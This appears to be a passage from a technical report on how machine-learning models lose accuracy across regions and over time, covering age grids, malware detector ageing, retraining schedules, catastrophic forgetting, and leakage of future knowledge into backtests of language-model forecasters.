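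| Areas held out | Overlap | Typical error (commuters) |
|---|---|---|
| West | 0.572 | 111.1 |
| East | 0.561 | 116.7 |
| Random | 0.566 | 101.2 |

The overlap was almost the same in all three tests. A random hold-out leaves neighbouring areas in the training data, so a model that relied on local patterns should have done clearly better on the random test. The model's typical error was lower in that test, by 9% compared with the west and 13% compared with the east. But the three tests used different areas, and large flows strongly affect this measure, so some of the difference may come from the areas themselves.

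The east and west both contain cities, suburbs and countryside. The losses were much larger when Huang and colleagues grouped areas by layout instead. The table shows the overlap for two of their four groups.

| Training data | Tested on rural areas | Tested on metropolitan areas |
|---|---|---|
| Rural areas | 0.722 | 0.033 |
| Metropolitan areas | 0.283 | 0.135 |
| All four groups | 0.730 | 0.107 |

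Most of the rural model's fall from 0.722 in rural areas to 0.033 in metropolitan areas reflects how hard metropolitan areas are to predict. Even a model trained on metropolitan areas scored only 0.135 there, so this difficulty accounts for 0.587 of the 0.689 fall. Training on the other region lowered scores more in rural areas, where the metropolitan model scored 0.283 and the rural model scored 0.722.

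### What made the losses large or small?

The table compares the tests that left a place or a type of condition out of training. The losses are in different units, so they cannot be ranked precisely.

| Test | Missing from training | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Commuting, east or west | Half of the country | Almost no change in overlap |
| Rainfall, US models abroad | The test continent | 1.4% to 5.0% more error than a local model |
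| Wealth from satellite images | The test countries | Correlation down from 0.57 to 0.45 in the harder of urban and rural areas |
| Tumour images | The test hospital | Accuracy down 22.9 points |
| Commuting, metropolitan to rural | Rural and other layouts | Overlap of 0.28, against 0.72 for a rural model |
| Cyclones, one ocean | Strong cyclones in that ocean | Storms still strengthened, usually less accurately |
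| Cyclones, worldwide | All strong tropical cyclones | Storms stalled or weakened in the forecasts |

Models often lost little performance even when tested far from where they were trained. The US rainfall models lost a few percent when tested across an ocean, while the tumour model failed when moved between hospitals that did the same job. Where losses were small, the training data already covered most of the conditions in the target. This explanation is easy to apply after a test, but beforehand a developer may not know which conditions matter. Even a minor difference in how laboratories stain their slides can matter, as it did for the tumour model.

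Broader training data generally helped more than special robustness methods. Adding US data to the training of the East Asian rainfall models cut their loss in Europe from 12.57% to 5.44%. The anchor regression penalty in the intensive-care study reduced squared error by 1% to 3%, and robustness methods were not consistently more accurate than ordinary training in DomainBed or on the TableShift tasks. But these results come from different problems, and none of the weather or commuting studies directly compared broader data with robustness methods. The intensive-care penalty also required no extra data, while a new radar network is expensive.

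More data helped only when it added relevant conditions. When tested across all types of area, the commuting model trained only on suburbs had an overlap of 0.594, almost the same as the 0.597 of the model trained on all the data. A developer with a limited budget may therefore do better to buy data from one varied region than from several similar ones. Where even a varied region is too different from the target, as with the children's hospital, a small amount of local data can help more than either.

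Neither local nor foreign records can help a model forecast a storm stronger than any yet observed. Sun and colleagues propose simulating such storms with physics-based models and adding them to the training data. They warn that it is not yet clear how to insert an artificial cyclone into realistic global weather data without causing forecasts that violate physics.

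## How do models age, and how much does updating restore?

A model usually becomes less accurate as time passes after its training period, but some of the drop may occur because later data are harder for any model to predict. Comparing the old model with one trained on recent data separates the two effects and shows how much a developer could gain by updating. Updating restored most of the performance that malware detectors had lost, even when few new examples were labeled, but careless updating made wildlife classifiers worse than not updating them at all.

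### The age grid

An age grid tests models of different ages on the same periods. For each period i, the developer trains one model on all data up to i, then tests every model on every period j. The figures here are invented results for a crop-mapping model.

| | Tested on 2020 | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained up to 2020** | 90% | 84% | 72% |
| **Trained up to 2021** | 90% | 86% | 75% |
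| **Trained up to 2022** | 89% | 86% | 80% |

The top row shows one model's accuracy falling by 18 points over two years, but even the model trained up to 2022 gets only 80% in that year. So 10 of the 18 points are lost because 2022 is a harder year, and 8 because the model is old. This is the four-cell comparison from the start of the report, with years instead of countries. The cells below the diagonal test models on periods before their last training year, where a low score would mean the model had forgotten something.

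Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, turn the comparison into a ratio. If A(t, τ) is the accuracy in period τ of a model trained at time t, then

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

In the example, the 2020 model keeps 72/80, or 90%, of a fresh model's accuracy in 2022. A similar case occurred in Yearbook, a collection of American high-school portraits used to predict each student's sex. Around 1970, one model scored about 99% on its own period and 77% on later years, yet it kept about 90% of a fresh model's accuracy. A fresh model must therefore have scored about 86%, so roughly 13 of the 22 lost points came from harder photographs and 9 from the model's age.

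A fresh model is not always a good baseline, because one trained on a single year's data may do worse than an older model trained on more. Iovine and colleagues cap the ratio at 1 in such cases, which hides the older model's advantage. As with transfer deterioration, a method can also score well on the ratio when its fresh version is poor. On satellite images of land use, ordinary fine-tuning was slightly more accurate in later years than a method called Synaptic Intelligence (27.1% against 26.8%), but it had a lower ratio (75.9% against 80.1%).

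The same study defines a model's stability horizon as the longest gap after which it still keeps a chosen share of a fresh model's accuracy. For fine-tuning on the satellite images, the horizon averaged 5.1 years. But the study set the share at only 60%, and fresh models averaged 32.5% accuracy, so a model with about 20% accuracy could count as stable.

### Do the most accurate models age fastest?

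The largest recent comparison of model types comes from Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*. They built age grids for three tasks:

- predicting sex from 37,921 Yearbook portraits taken between 1905 and 2013
- predicting star ratings from 300,000 Amazon reviews written between 2014 and 2023
- sorting scientific preprints from 2000 to 2025 into seven subjects

The portrait tests covered 21 models: 12 neural networks trained from scratch, in four families and three sizes, and nine pretrained image models with frozen weights and a newly trained final layer. The table gives average accuracy for five of them. Guessing would score about 50%, so the last column divides each model's drop in accuracy by its original lead over guessing.

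| Model | Last training year | Later years | Fall | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 points | 32% |
| ConvNeXt (pretrained) | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 points | 31% |
| Small vision transformer | 74.2% | 64.6% | 9.6 points | 40% |
| DINOv3 (pretrained) | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 points | 50% |
| Small fully connected network | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 points | 37% |

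Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that make a model accurate in its own period, such as fine detail around the eyes, are the first to stop being informative. The convolutional networks did lose the most points, but they also started with the highest accuracy and were still the most accurate on later years. A developer who chose the model whose accuracy fell least would get the small fully connected network, which was 16.7 points less accurate on those years than the large convolutional one.

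Average accuracy fell towards 50% for every model as the gap between training and testing grew. These averages may exaggerate the effect of age. With tests ending in 2013, only models trained on portraits from before 1914 could have a gap of 100 years, and those models had very few portraits to learn from. Models trained only on 1905 portraits scored between 45% and 51% on later years. Some test years were also hard. Of the 21 models trained up to 1978, 18 did better on later portraits than on those from 1978 itself.

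The Amazon reviews give better support for the warning about accurate models. Among models trained only on reviews from the first half of 2014, a recurrent network, which reads words in order, started with a lower error than a simple network that ignores word order (0.790 against 0.836), but it had a higher error on later reviews (1.073 against 0.972). With later training cutoffs, the recurrent network usually had the lower error on future reviews too. The choice between them therefore depends on how long the developer expects to go without retraining.

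On the preprints, the model families trained for the task lost only about 3 points each. All of them used word representations from a pretrained language model, which may already have learned vocabulary from the test years.

### Malware detectors in time order

Malware detectors age quickly because attackers change their programs to evade them. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed how badly random splits had hidden this. The study used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged apps that are malware with the share of malware that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1.

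On random splits, the malware detectors Drebin and MaMaDroid scored 0.91 and 0.83. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, they scored 0.58 and 0.32. An unrealistic mix of apps could hide this decline. With 90% malware in both the training and test data, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 on random splits and 0.96 in time order, but a detector that flagged every app would have scored 0.95.

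Pendlebury and colleagues therefore require three things of a test: training apps must be older than test apps, malware and harmless apps must come from the same dates, and the test must contain a realistic share of malware. They summarise N monthly scores f₁ to f_N as the area under time:

AUT = (1/(N − 1)) × Σₖ (fₖ + fₖ₊₁)/2

AUT is an average over the test months in which the first and last months count half as much as the others. Over two years, a deep-learning detector had an AUT of 0.64, compared with 0.58 for Drebin, though Drebin scored higher for the first few months.

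Later work found the same decline over a longer period. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They trained boosted trees on apps from 2013 and 2014. F1 was 0.97 on held-out apps from those years, 0.59 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 0.47 on apps from 2018 onward. The share of malware varied between years, which affects F1 but not the detector's miss rate. The miss rate rose from 1.7% to 50.5% and then 64.1%.

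Results from a single start date can also be misleading. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on one year and tested them on the next, using four pairs of years. The detector MalScan scored 0.45, 0.42 and 0.53 in the first three tests, well behind another detector, Drebin, each time. In the fourth, MalScan scored 0.83 and Drebin 0.80. The researchers call this "temporal luck" and recommend reporting the average and standard deviation over several splits.

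They also found that switching app stores could hurt performance as much as the passage of time. Drebin scored 0.66 on apps from smaller stores when trained on such apps, but 0.27 when trained on apps from Google Play. If a test changes both the year and the mix of stores, its results cannot show whether age caused the drop.

### Wild-Time and its control

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) extended tests over time to six tasks. It compared ordinary models trained on earlier periods with control models trained on a mixture of all periods, testing both on the same later data. The mortality row gives AUROC, and the others give accuracy.

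| Task | Earlier period | Later period | Later period, trained on all periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex from school portraits | 98.0% | 79.5% | 94.6% |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% | 57.8% |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0% | 61.3% | 57.2% |
| Death in hospital | 90.9% | 72.9% | 91.0% |
| News category from headline | 79.4% | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| Subject of a preprint from its title | 53.8% | 45.9% | 52.1% |

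In five tasks, the control of training on later records recovered most of the fall in performance, so the later data were not much harder. It did not help with readmission, so the model's age is a poor explanation for the 11.7-point fall on that task. Yao and colleagues nevertheless describe the control as ruling out harder data as the cause in every task.

These falls are also larger than a developer should generally expect, because the researchers chose datasets in which accuracy dropped substantially, then tried a range of split dates and kept the one with the largest drop. Even so, the average fall in the table is 11.5 points, about 15% of the starting score, which is less than the 20% in the paper's abstract.

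None of the 12 alternatives to ordinary training was consistently better. Training on the periods in order, which gives the latest ones more influence, raised accuracy on later preprints from 45.9% to 50.3% but lowered it on the satellite images from 54.1% to 44.3%.

### Gradual decline, sudden breaks and seasonal return

Average scores can hide the timing of a model's failures. The invented figures below give an old model's accuracy as a percentage of a fresh model's for each of five quarters.

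| Pattern | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual decline | 98 | 94 | 90 | 86 | 82 | 90 |
| Sudden break | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 75 | 90 |
| Seasonal return | 90 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 90 | 90 |

When a model declines gradually, its scores on an age grid fall with distance from the diagonal. After a sudden break, every model trained before it does badly on every later period, even if the model is only a month old. The online retailer's "buy one, get two free" promotion was such a break. When the change is seasonal, a model trained in spring does worse in autumn and improves again the next spring.

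Each pattern needs a different response. Regular retraining suits a gradual decline. After a break, the developer needs new data quickly and may have to drop older data that no longer apply. If earlier conditions return, old data and even old models are worth keeping. Wild-Time deliberately covers gradual change and leaves out datasets with sudden shifts, so its results are little guide to how a model would perform after a break.

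### Tests that let the model update

Wild-Time includes both fixed and streaming tests. A fixed test measures robustness by training a model once and checking its accuracy on all later periods. A streaming test measures adaptability by letting the developer update the model as each period's data arrive, then testing it on the next period or the next few.

*Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding streaming test, using photographs from 546 fixed wildlife cameras. The researchers divided each camera's record into intervals of about 30 days. After each interval, a model could train on all of that camera's labelled photographs so far. They then tested it on the next interval, giving each species equal weight. They started with BioCLIP 2, a pretrained model that can identify more than 800,000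 species. The table shows average accuracy for 20 of the cameras.

| Approach | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2 without updates | 75.8% |
| Ordinary retraining on all photographs so far | 53.2% |
| Retraining with the researchers' improved method | 82.2% |
| Improved method, trained on every interval including future ones | 90.4% |

Ordinary retraining lowered accuracy at all 20 cameras. The main reason is probably that a camera photographs only the animals that happen to pass it. On average, the two most common species made up about 71% of a camera's photographs, and the two rarest had only about 49 photographs between them. The model learned to favour common animals and lost some of its ability to recognise rare ones. The improved method changes only a small set of added weights and corrects for the imbalance between species.

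The improved method still did worse than no updating at five of the 20 cameras. Its largest gains came where BioCLIP 2 had performed poorly before updating, such as a rise from 55.8% to 82.6% at one camera. Local examples therefore help most where the original model is weak, as they did at the children's hospital in the intensive-care study. The last row of the table is not a realistic target, because no developer can train on next month's photographs.

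The most recent model was not always the best for the next interval. Jeon and colleagues attribute this to returning seasons and abrupt ecological changes. Accuracy rose when they chose the best earlier model for each interval, but they used that interval's answers to make the choice. A developer would need a way to recognise which past interval the next one will resemble.

Deciding when to update is also hard. In a set of cases where updating helped half the time, simple rules based on the model's confidence or on image features did about as well as guessing. A perfect rule would have been about 11% better.

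### The adaptation curve

An adaptation curve plots a model's accuracy on the target against the number of target examples it has learned from. Accuracy with no target examples measures robustness. In this invented case, a developer chooses between models P and Q for mapping crops in a new region.

| Labelled fields from the region | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
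| **Model P** | 74% | 76% | 77% | 78% | 78% | 79% | 79% |
| **Model Q** | 62% | 71% | 77% | 80% | 82% | 84% | 85% |

P is more robust, leading by 12 points before either model sees local data. Q adapts better, and it catches up at 100 fields and leads after that. P is the better choice for a developer who can afford only 50 labelled fields, and Q for one who already has 300.

If labels arrive during use, the developer should also count the errors made while Q is still less accurate than P. Suppose 50 labelled fields arrive at the end of each month and the model makes the same number of predictions every month. Q matches P's accuracy in the third month, but its total number of correct predictions doesn't match P's until the end of the seventh. If the region's farming changes before then, P may have been the better choice.

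In the malware tests, Pendlebury and colleagues labelled the apps a detector was least certain about each month, added them to its training data and retrained it. The scores are area under time (AUT) for F1 over two years.

| Apps labelled over two years | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.577 | 0.317 |
| 709 (1%) | 0.708 | 0.456 |
| 3,589 (5%) | 0.782 | 0.615 |
| 7,189 (10%) | 0.796 | 0.656 |
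| 71,988 (all) | 0.818 | 0.679 |

Labelling 1% of the apps gave Drebin 54% of the improvement it got from labelling them all, and labelling 5% gave it 85%. That 5% is about 150 apps a month, or less than two days' work at the rate of 80 a day that the researchers cite for an average company. Using labels from antivirus programs would avoid this work, but their verdicts can take about a year to stabilize, which is too long for the monthly updates in this test.

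Some of the improvement is possible without new data. Increasing the share of malware in MaMaDroid's original training set from 10% to 50% raised its score from 0.317 to 0.527, a larger gain than it got from labelling 1% of the new apps. Developers should therefore tune the old model before measuring how much an update helps.

A language model can also adapt from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The developer could draw the same curve by varying the number of examples from the new period or region. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for updating language models, includes tasks with examples in the prompt, but only to check general abilities that do not depend on the date, so those tasks do not show how well such examples make up for old training data.

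### How often should a developer retrain?

Retraining more often is not always better. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) compares retraining schedules on two sets of sales data. For forecasts of a single figure, the best interval was three to four weeks on one dataset and eight to ten on the other. For forecasts of a range of possible sales, the best intervals were shorter, about two and four weeks respectively.

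*Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) also finds that infrequent retraining harms forecasts of a range more than forecasts of a single figure. Single-figure forecasts often stayed as accurate with less retraining, and they changed less from one update to the next, which helps a shop that uses them to order stock. But some results got steadily worse as retraining became less frequent.

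Another option is to retrain only when a monitor detects a change. In a test in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), this cut retraining costs by about 73% compared with continuous retraining, but made the model modestly worse at separating high-risk from low-risk cases. The approach depends on the monitor detecting harmful changes, and in the wildlife study simple monitoring signals hardly helped.

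The developer must also decide how much old data to keep. An expanding window keeps all of it, and a rolling window keeps only the recent part. A compromise is to give each example less weight as it ages. If the weight falls by 10% a month, a year-old example counts 28% as much as a new one (0.9¹²). *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives a method for choosing weights between these extremes. Its guarantees assume that the data change randomly, so they may not hold if the data follow a steady trend.

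### Forgetting older periods

Li and colleagues found that language models updated only on new web pages became much worse at predicting text from earlier years. They trained the models on the first of 114 monthly collections of web pages, dating from May 2013 to July 2024, then updated them on each later collection in turn.

Replay, which mixes old data into each update, was the remedy that worked best. In one version, half of each month's training text was new and the other half came equally from all earlier months. With a learning rate that fell over successive updates, replay nearly matched a series of models retrained from scratch about every two years. The updated model used 440 billion tokens (pieces of words) in total, while the retrained series used 1.16 trillion, about 2.6 times as many.

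Replaying too much old text slows the learning of new material. If each update gives every month so far an equal share, new text makes up only 1% of the hundredth month's update. The best amount of replay depends on the subject. Replay helped on mathematics questions and on the documentation of NumPy, a long-established programming library. It hurt on programming questions from Stack Overflow and on the documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library that changes quickly. Old text on such subjects can contain instructions that no longer work.

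Developers sometimes have to delete old data, for example when permission to keep it expires. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes a form of replay that needs no stored examples. The model generates samples before an update, and training then penalises changes to its predictions on them. This method eliminated forgetting in a small experiment where a model learned four tasks in sequence, including addition and sorting. On ordinary text, the samples could also replace real pretraining data. The experiments varied the task or the kind of text but not the date, so they do not show whether a model's own samples would preserve rare facts from a particular year.

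An age grid can show whether forgetting matters in practice. If a model updated in winter does worse than last spring's model when spring returns, the developer has lost something useful. The loss may be harmless if the model's score falls only on conditions that will never return, such as the photographic styles of the 1930s.

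## Can a model trained on the whole internet be backtested?

A backtest of a broadly pretrained model is clean only if it uses events from after the model's training data ended, and few such events exist for a new model. To test on older events, a developer has to remove what the model already knows about them or correct for it. Nine models told to ignore later events kept about half of the advantage they got from knowing them. Training a separate model for each past year avoids the problem, but the developer is then testing a much smaller model than the one they want to use.

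### The two-date rule

In a walk-forward test, the developer retrains the model at each step, so the training data always end before the forecast. A pretrained model has often been trained on data from years after the forecasts in the test, so its backtest has to account for both the date of the inputs and the training cutoff. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, give the example of a forecast for January 2010 that uses share returns only up to December 2009 but comes from a model trained on data up to 2015. The inputs contain no future data, but the model has learned from six more years of market history.

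Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, a system for testing forecasts by language models, write the rule as

training cutoff ≤ forecast date < date the outcome becomes known

Suppose a model's training data end on 31 January 2025. A developer can set the forecast date to 1 March 2025 for a question that resolves in April. A forecast date of 1 December 2024 breaks the rule even if the question resolves in April, because the training data may cover what happened in December and January.

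The rule leaves little to test on. To compare several models on the same questions, a developer can use only questions from after their latest training cutoff, and every new model moves that date later.

Published cutoffs are also inexact. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. The model normally gave no date for the meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that November, but it gave the correct date when the prompt stated that its cutoff was November. This may have been a guess, since in October the press was already discussing a visit. The model's release date is a safer limit, unless the company later adds recent facts to the instructions the model receives with every conversation. But using the release date shortens the test period further.

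### How the answer gets into the test

Most obviously, a model can "forecast" from memory that Argentina will win the 2022 football World Cup, because its training data include reports of the final.

Search can also leak later information. Search engines let users limit results by date, but websites update old pages, sidebars show current headlines, and the recorded dates are often wrong. Paleka and colleagues searched for the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, limiting the results to January to September. They found a page dated 14 January that mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October. The ranking of results can also reflect later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 put the city's virology institute near the top, although it became famous only with the pandemic.

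*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) measured leakage through search in three models. It used 827 questions that resolved after all three models' cutoffs, so the answers could not have been in their training data. The researchers split each model's written reasoning into separate claims, checked when each claim first became public, and weighted the claims by their effect on the forecast. Claims that became public after the forecast date made up less than 1% of the weighted total without search and between 16.7% and 18.5% with date-limited search.

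The choice of questions can also reveal answers. In 2021, somebody might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A developer who runs a backtest in 2025 and includes only questions with known answers can include this one only if the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test and at least 10% in another had this flaw.

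Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have a related problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which hardly anyone would have thought to ask beforehand. On one set of these questions, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time. Developers can fix this by keeping only questions for which they could by now have confirmed any of the possible answers, though this leaves fewer questions.

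### Is any country unseen?

Similar reasoning applies to place, except that a developer working in Rwanda can use a model whose training data include Rwanda, whereas nobody can use next year's data. Whether including Rwandan data counts as leakage depends on what information the developer would have in practice.

| Rwandan material in the pretraining data | Is it leakage? | What a good score in Rwanda supports |
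|---|---|---|
| Satellite images without harvest records | No, if similar images exist wherever the model will be used | Use in countries with images but no harvest records |
| Harvest reports from earlier years | Yes, if the claim is about countries without such reports | Use in countries with similar reports |
| Harvest reports for the test season | Yes, if the model is meant to forecast harvests | Very little about forecasting |

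A developer can withhold every Rwandan harvest record from the final stage of training, as in the earlier maize test, but this doesn't control what data earlier stages used. The satellite features may come from a model that someone else pretrained on images of the whole world. A language model is harder still to check, because its training data may include Rwandan farming news, government statistics and research papers. That data may cover every country to some degree, which would leave no unseen country to test on.

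The developer can still separate the test by time, using harvests from after the training cutoff. The model cannot have memorized those outcomes, but the test does not show how it would do in a country missing from its pretraining data. To measure that, the developer would need a model pretrained without data about that country.

### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

The simplest remedy is to tell the model in the prompt to use only knowledge from before a given date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models with 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 questions resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and about 276 resolved after the latest. The instruction set the limit at 1 January 2023, before any question resolved. If the instruction worked, the models would do about equally well on both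 groups.

The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| | Resolved before every cutoff | Resolved after every cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters | 0.232 | 0.243 |
| Average of the models | 0.11 | 0.24 |

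People found the two groups about equally hard, but the models did far better on the older questions. The paper labels these model scores as results with the instruction, but its other figures imply that they are results without it. The instruction closed 48% of the gap, leaving a difference of about 0.07. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress.

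Reading the model's reasoning does not reveal the problem. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, 98.8% of the answers from models trained to reason at length did not refer to later events. Yet these models had a larger gap than the others (0.097 against 0.067).

Some of the remaining gap may come from general background knowledge rather than remembered outcomes, because a model knows more about 2023 than about the months after its training ended. But the instruction was meant to exclude that background too. The method takes almost no effort to run, but it does not make a 2025 model behave like one from January 2023.

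### False-date tests

A developer can check whether a model follows an instruction to ignore knowledge from after a given date, even without knowing any outcomes. In *Fake Date Tests* (2026), Eliseev and Seleznev gave models the same economic figures with two different dates, May 2005 and February 2030. The figures were a US central bank interest rate of 3.0%, growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%. Both prompts included an instruction to use no knowledge from after May 2002 except these figures. A model that followed the instruction should make the same range of forecasts in both cases.

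The researchers tested Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 80 dates from 2005 to 2025, asking for forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth. All three models failed the test for all three variables, and the differences between forecasts made with the real date and the false date were especially large around the financial crisis and the pandemic. When the prompt gave the figures for November 2008 with the real date, the models usually inferred that a recession was starting. With the false date, they put more emphasis on the risk of inflation and forecast higher interest rates.

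A failure does not prove that a model used later information, because the date itself can affect its answers. Eliseev and Seleznev checked for this by comparing several future dates. The forecasts usually differed less between those dates than between the real date and 2030, though Qwen3's growth forecasts also changed with the season. A model that uses later information can also pass, for example if it uses that information the same way in both prompts.

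The test needs no retraining, but each model must generate 48,000 answers, at 100 per prompt. It only detects a problem, so a developer whose model fails still has no usable score.

### Hiding names and adjusting outputs

Another approach is to make the memories harder to use. A developer can replace "Nvidia" with "company 1" so that the model cannot recall what happened to Nvidia's shares. This also keeps the model from using legitimate knowledge about what the company does.

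Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, propose an alternative called FinCAD, which changes the model's output instead. Before choosing each word, a language model gives every candidate a score. FinCAD runs the model twice, once with the financial data and once with a prompt designed to draw out its memories, then subtracts part of the second score:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

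Suppose "buy" scores 2 and "sell" scores 1 when the model has the data, and 3 and 0 when it answers from memory. With α = 0.5, both adjusted scores are 1.5, so the model no longer prefers buying. FinCAD raises α when the model is unusually confident about how a company's shares moved after a particular date, and sets it to zero when the model is less confident than usual.

The researchers had 11 models trade a fund that follows the S&P 500 share index from 2010 to 2020, then again in 2025, after every model's training cutoff. They ranked the models by Sharpe ratio in each period. The table gives the rank correlation between the two periods, averaged over all 330 possible groups of seven models.

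| Correction to the 2010–2020 test | Rank correlation with 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.779 |
| Names hidden | 0.547 |
| Stronger instruction to ignore later events | 0.482 |
| FinCAD | 0.846 |

Hiding names and strengthening the instruction both made the old test less predictive of 2025 results. FinCAD made it slightly more predictive, but the gain of 0.067 could be chance, since the comparison used only 11 models, one fund and one year of later data.

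FinCAD did at least mainly affect the period it was meant to. One model, Qwen2.5-14B, traded Nvidia shares from 2010 to 2020 and turned $100,000 into $1,089,000 without FinCAD and $237,000 with it. Its result for 2025 did not change. But nobody knows what the model would have earned if it had not memorized past data, so there is no way to tell whether $237,000 is the right figure.

The method runs the model twice for each word it generates, and it requires access to internal scores that many companies do not provide. It can also damage the model's other abilities. With a fixed α, one of five models lost 21.3 percentage points on a test of school mathematics. The researchers tried the method only on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

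### Frozen archives and filtered search

To stop leakage through search, a developer can replace the live web with a fixed archive. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. For each question, the database returns only material from before the forecast date. The questions come from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, so the researchers can also compare each forecast with the market price on the same date.

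The archive does not stop a model from answering from what it learned in training. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing nine models from before the test period, which meant using older models. Searching the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of them. Qwen3-32B had the best result, improving from 0.234 to 0.179. The archive hurt forecasts most on entertainment questions, such as whether a song would reach number one. Most songs do not, but Reddit users were enthusiastic about the contenders.

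These gains may be too high because of how the researchers chose the questions. They started with 3,427 yes-or-no markets and used a program that was given each result to measure how well earlier Reddit posts supported it. They kept only markets with strong evidence, then balanced the numbers of yes and no results, which left 216. The evidence filter favours questions on which Reddit posts pointed to the right answer, and the balancing changes the odds, since 83% of the original markets resolved no. The test fairly compares search tools on well-covered questions, but it probably overstates how much an archive would help on a typical one.

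Filtering live search gives access to more material. In OracleProto, a second model that never sees the question reads each date-limited search result and removes any that contain later information. An audit after this step found leakage in 1.37% of the results.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie also check the forecaster's reasoning. Their system dates every claim, searches again if it finds a violation, and makes the final forecast from only the approved claims. On 1,942 questions from before the models' cutoffs, this reduced leakage by 83% to 89% compared with date-limited search, and accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.5 points. But the model that makes the final forecast still has the information it memorized in training, and the simulated-ignorance study found that a forecast can depend on such information even when the reasoning shows no sign of it.

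### Scores adjusted for leakage

A developer can try to measure leakage and subtract it instead of preventing it. The usual check compares a model's scores before and after its training cutoff, but Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that it is unreliable. They tested five leading models on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised the answers. Four still did significantly better on the questions that resolved earlier, by up to 0.061 on the Brier scale. A model has more relevant background for events soon after its cutoff, and the check can't distinguish this legitimate advantage from leakage.

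Zhang and Stadie proved that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot separate leakage from the loss of background knowledge, however many questions a developer collects. One solution is to add a control model that has no leakage and loses background knowledge at the same rate as the tested model. Suppose the tested model has a Brier score of 0.15 on older questions and 0.21 on newer ones, while the control has 0.19 and 0.23. The differences are 0.06 and 0.04, so the estimated leakage is 0.02. Adding this to the tested model's score on the older questions gives an adjusted score of 0.17.

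The other solution is to compare the model's performance just before and just after its training cutoff. Background knowledge should become outdated gradually, so a sudden drop at the cutoff suggests leakage. This comparison measures the effect only around that date and does not correct the whole backtest.

Even a partial memory can greatly improve a score. If a model's honest forecast has a squared error of b, and memory moves the forecast a fraction w of the way to the true outcome, the remaining error is (1 − w)²b. The improvement is therefore

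b − (1 − w)²b = b × w(2 − w)

Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would give an event a 40% chance, and the event happens. The squared error is 0.36. If memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls by three-quarters, to 0.09. The formula also shows that leakage matters most for surprising events, for which b is large.

To check their methods, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same documents, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. On questions with no added documents, the copies did equally well. With 64 documents per question, the copy that had the outcomes was better by 0.063. The cutoff-based method detected this leakage but estimated it at 0.052, about twice the average improvement of 0.024 across the affected questions. The documents had also made the model more likely to answer no, which lowered its scores after the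 cutoff.

For models in public use, the results depend on which models they are compared with. GPT-5.5's lead over archived live forecasts from two earlier GPT-5 models fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, which suggests leakage. Its lead over two newer control models fell by only 0.034, which was not statistically significant. The choice of control can also create a false alarm. One model showed no significant leakage when compared with GPT-5, but switching to the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the estimate to 0.055. The developer also has to pay to run a second model on every question. A result of "no leakage" rules out only large effects, because the smallest effects the methods could reliably detect in these tests were between about 0.05 and 0.11.

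### Training only on data up to a date

The most direct remedy is to train a new model for each test date. Eliseev and Seleznev note that this is expensive and that researchers have done it only with language models far smaller than current ones. One of the larger attempts is Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that its creators call a "vintage language model from 1930". A good backtest of a small model trained this way is reliable evidence about that model, but not about a much larger one trained on today's internet.

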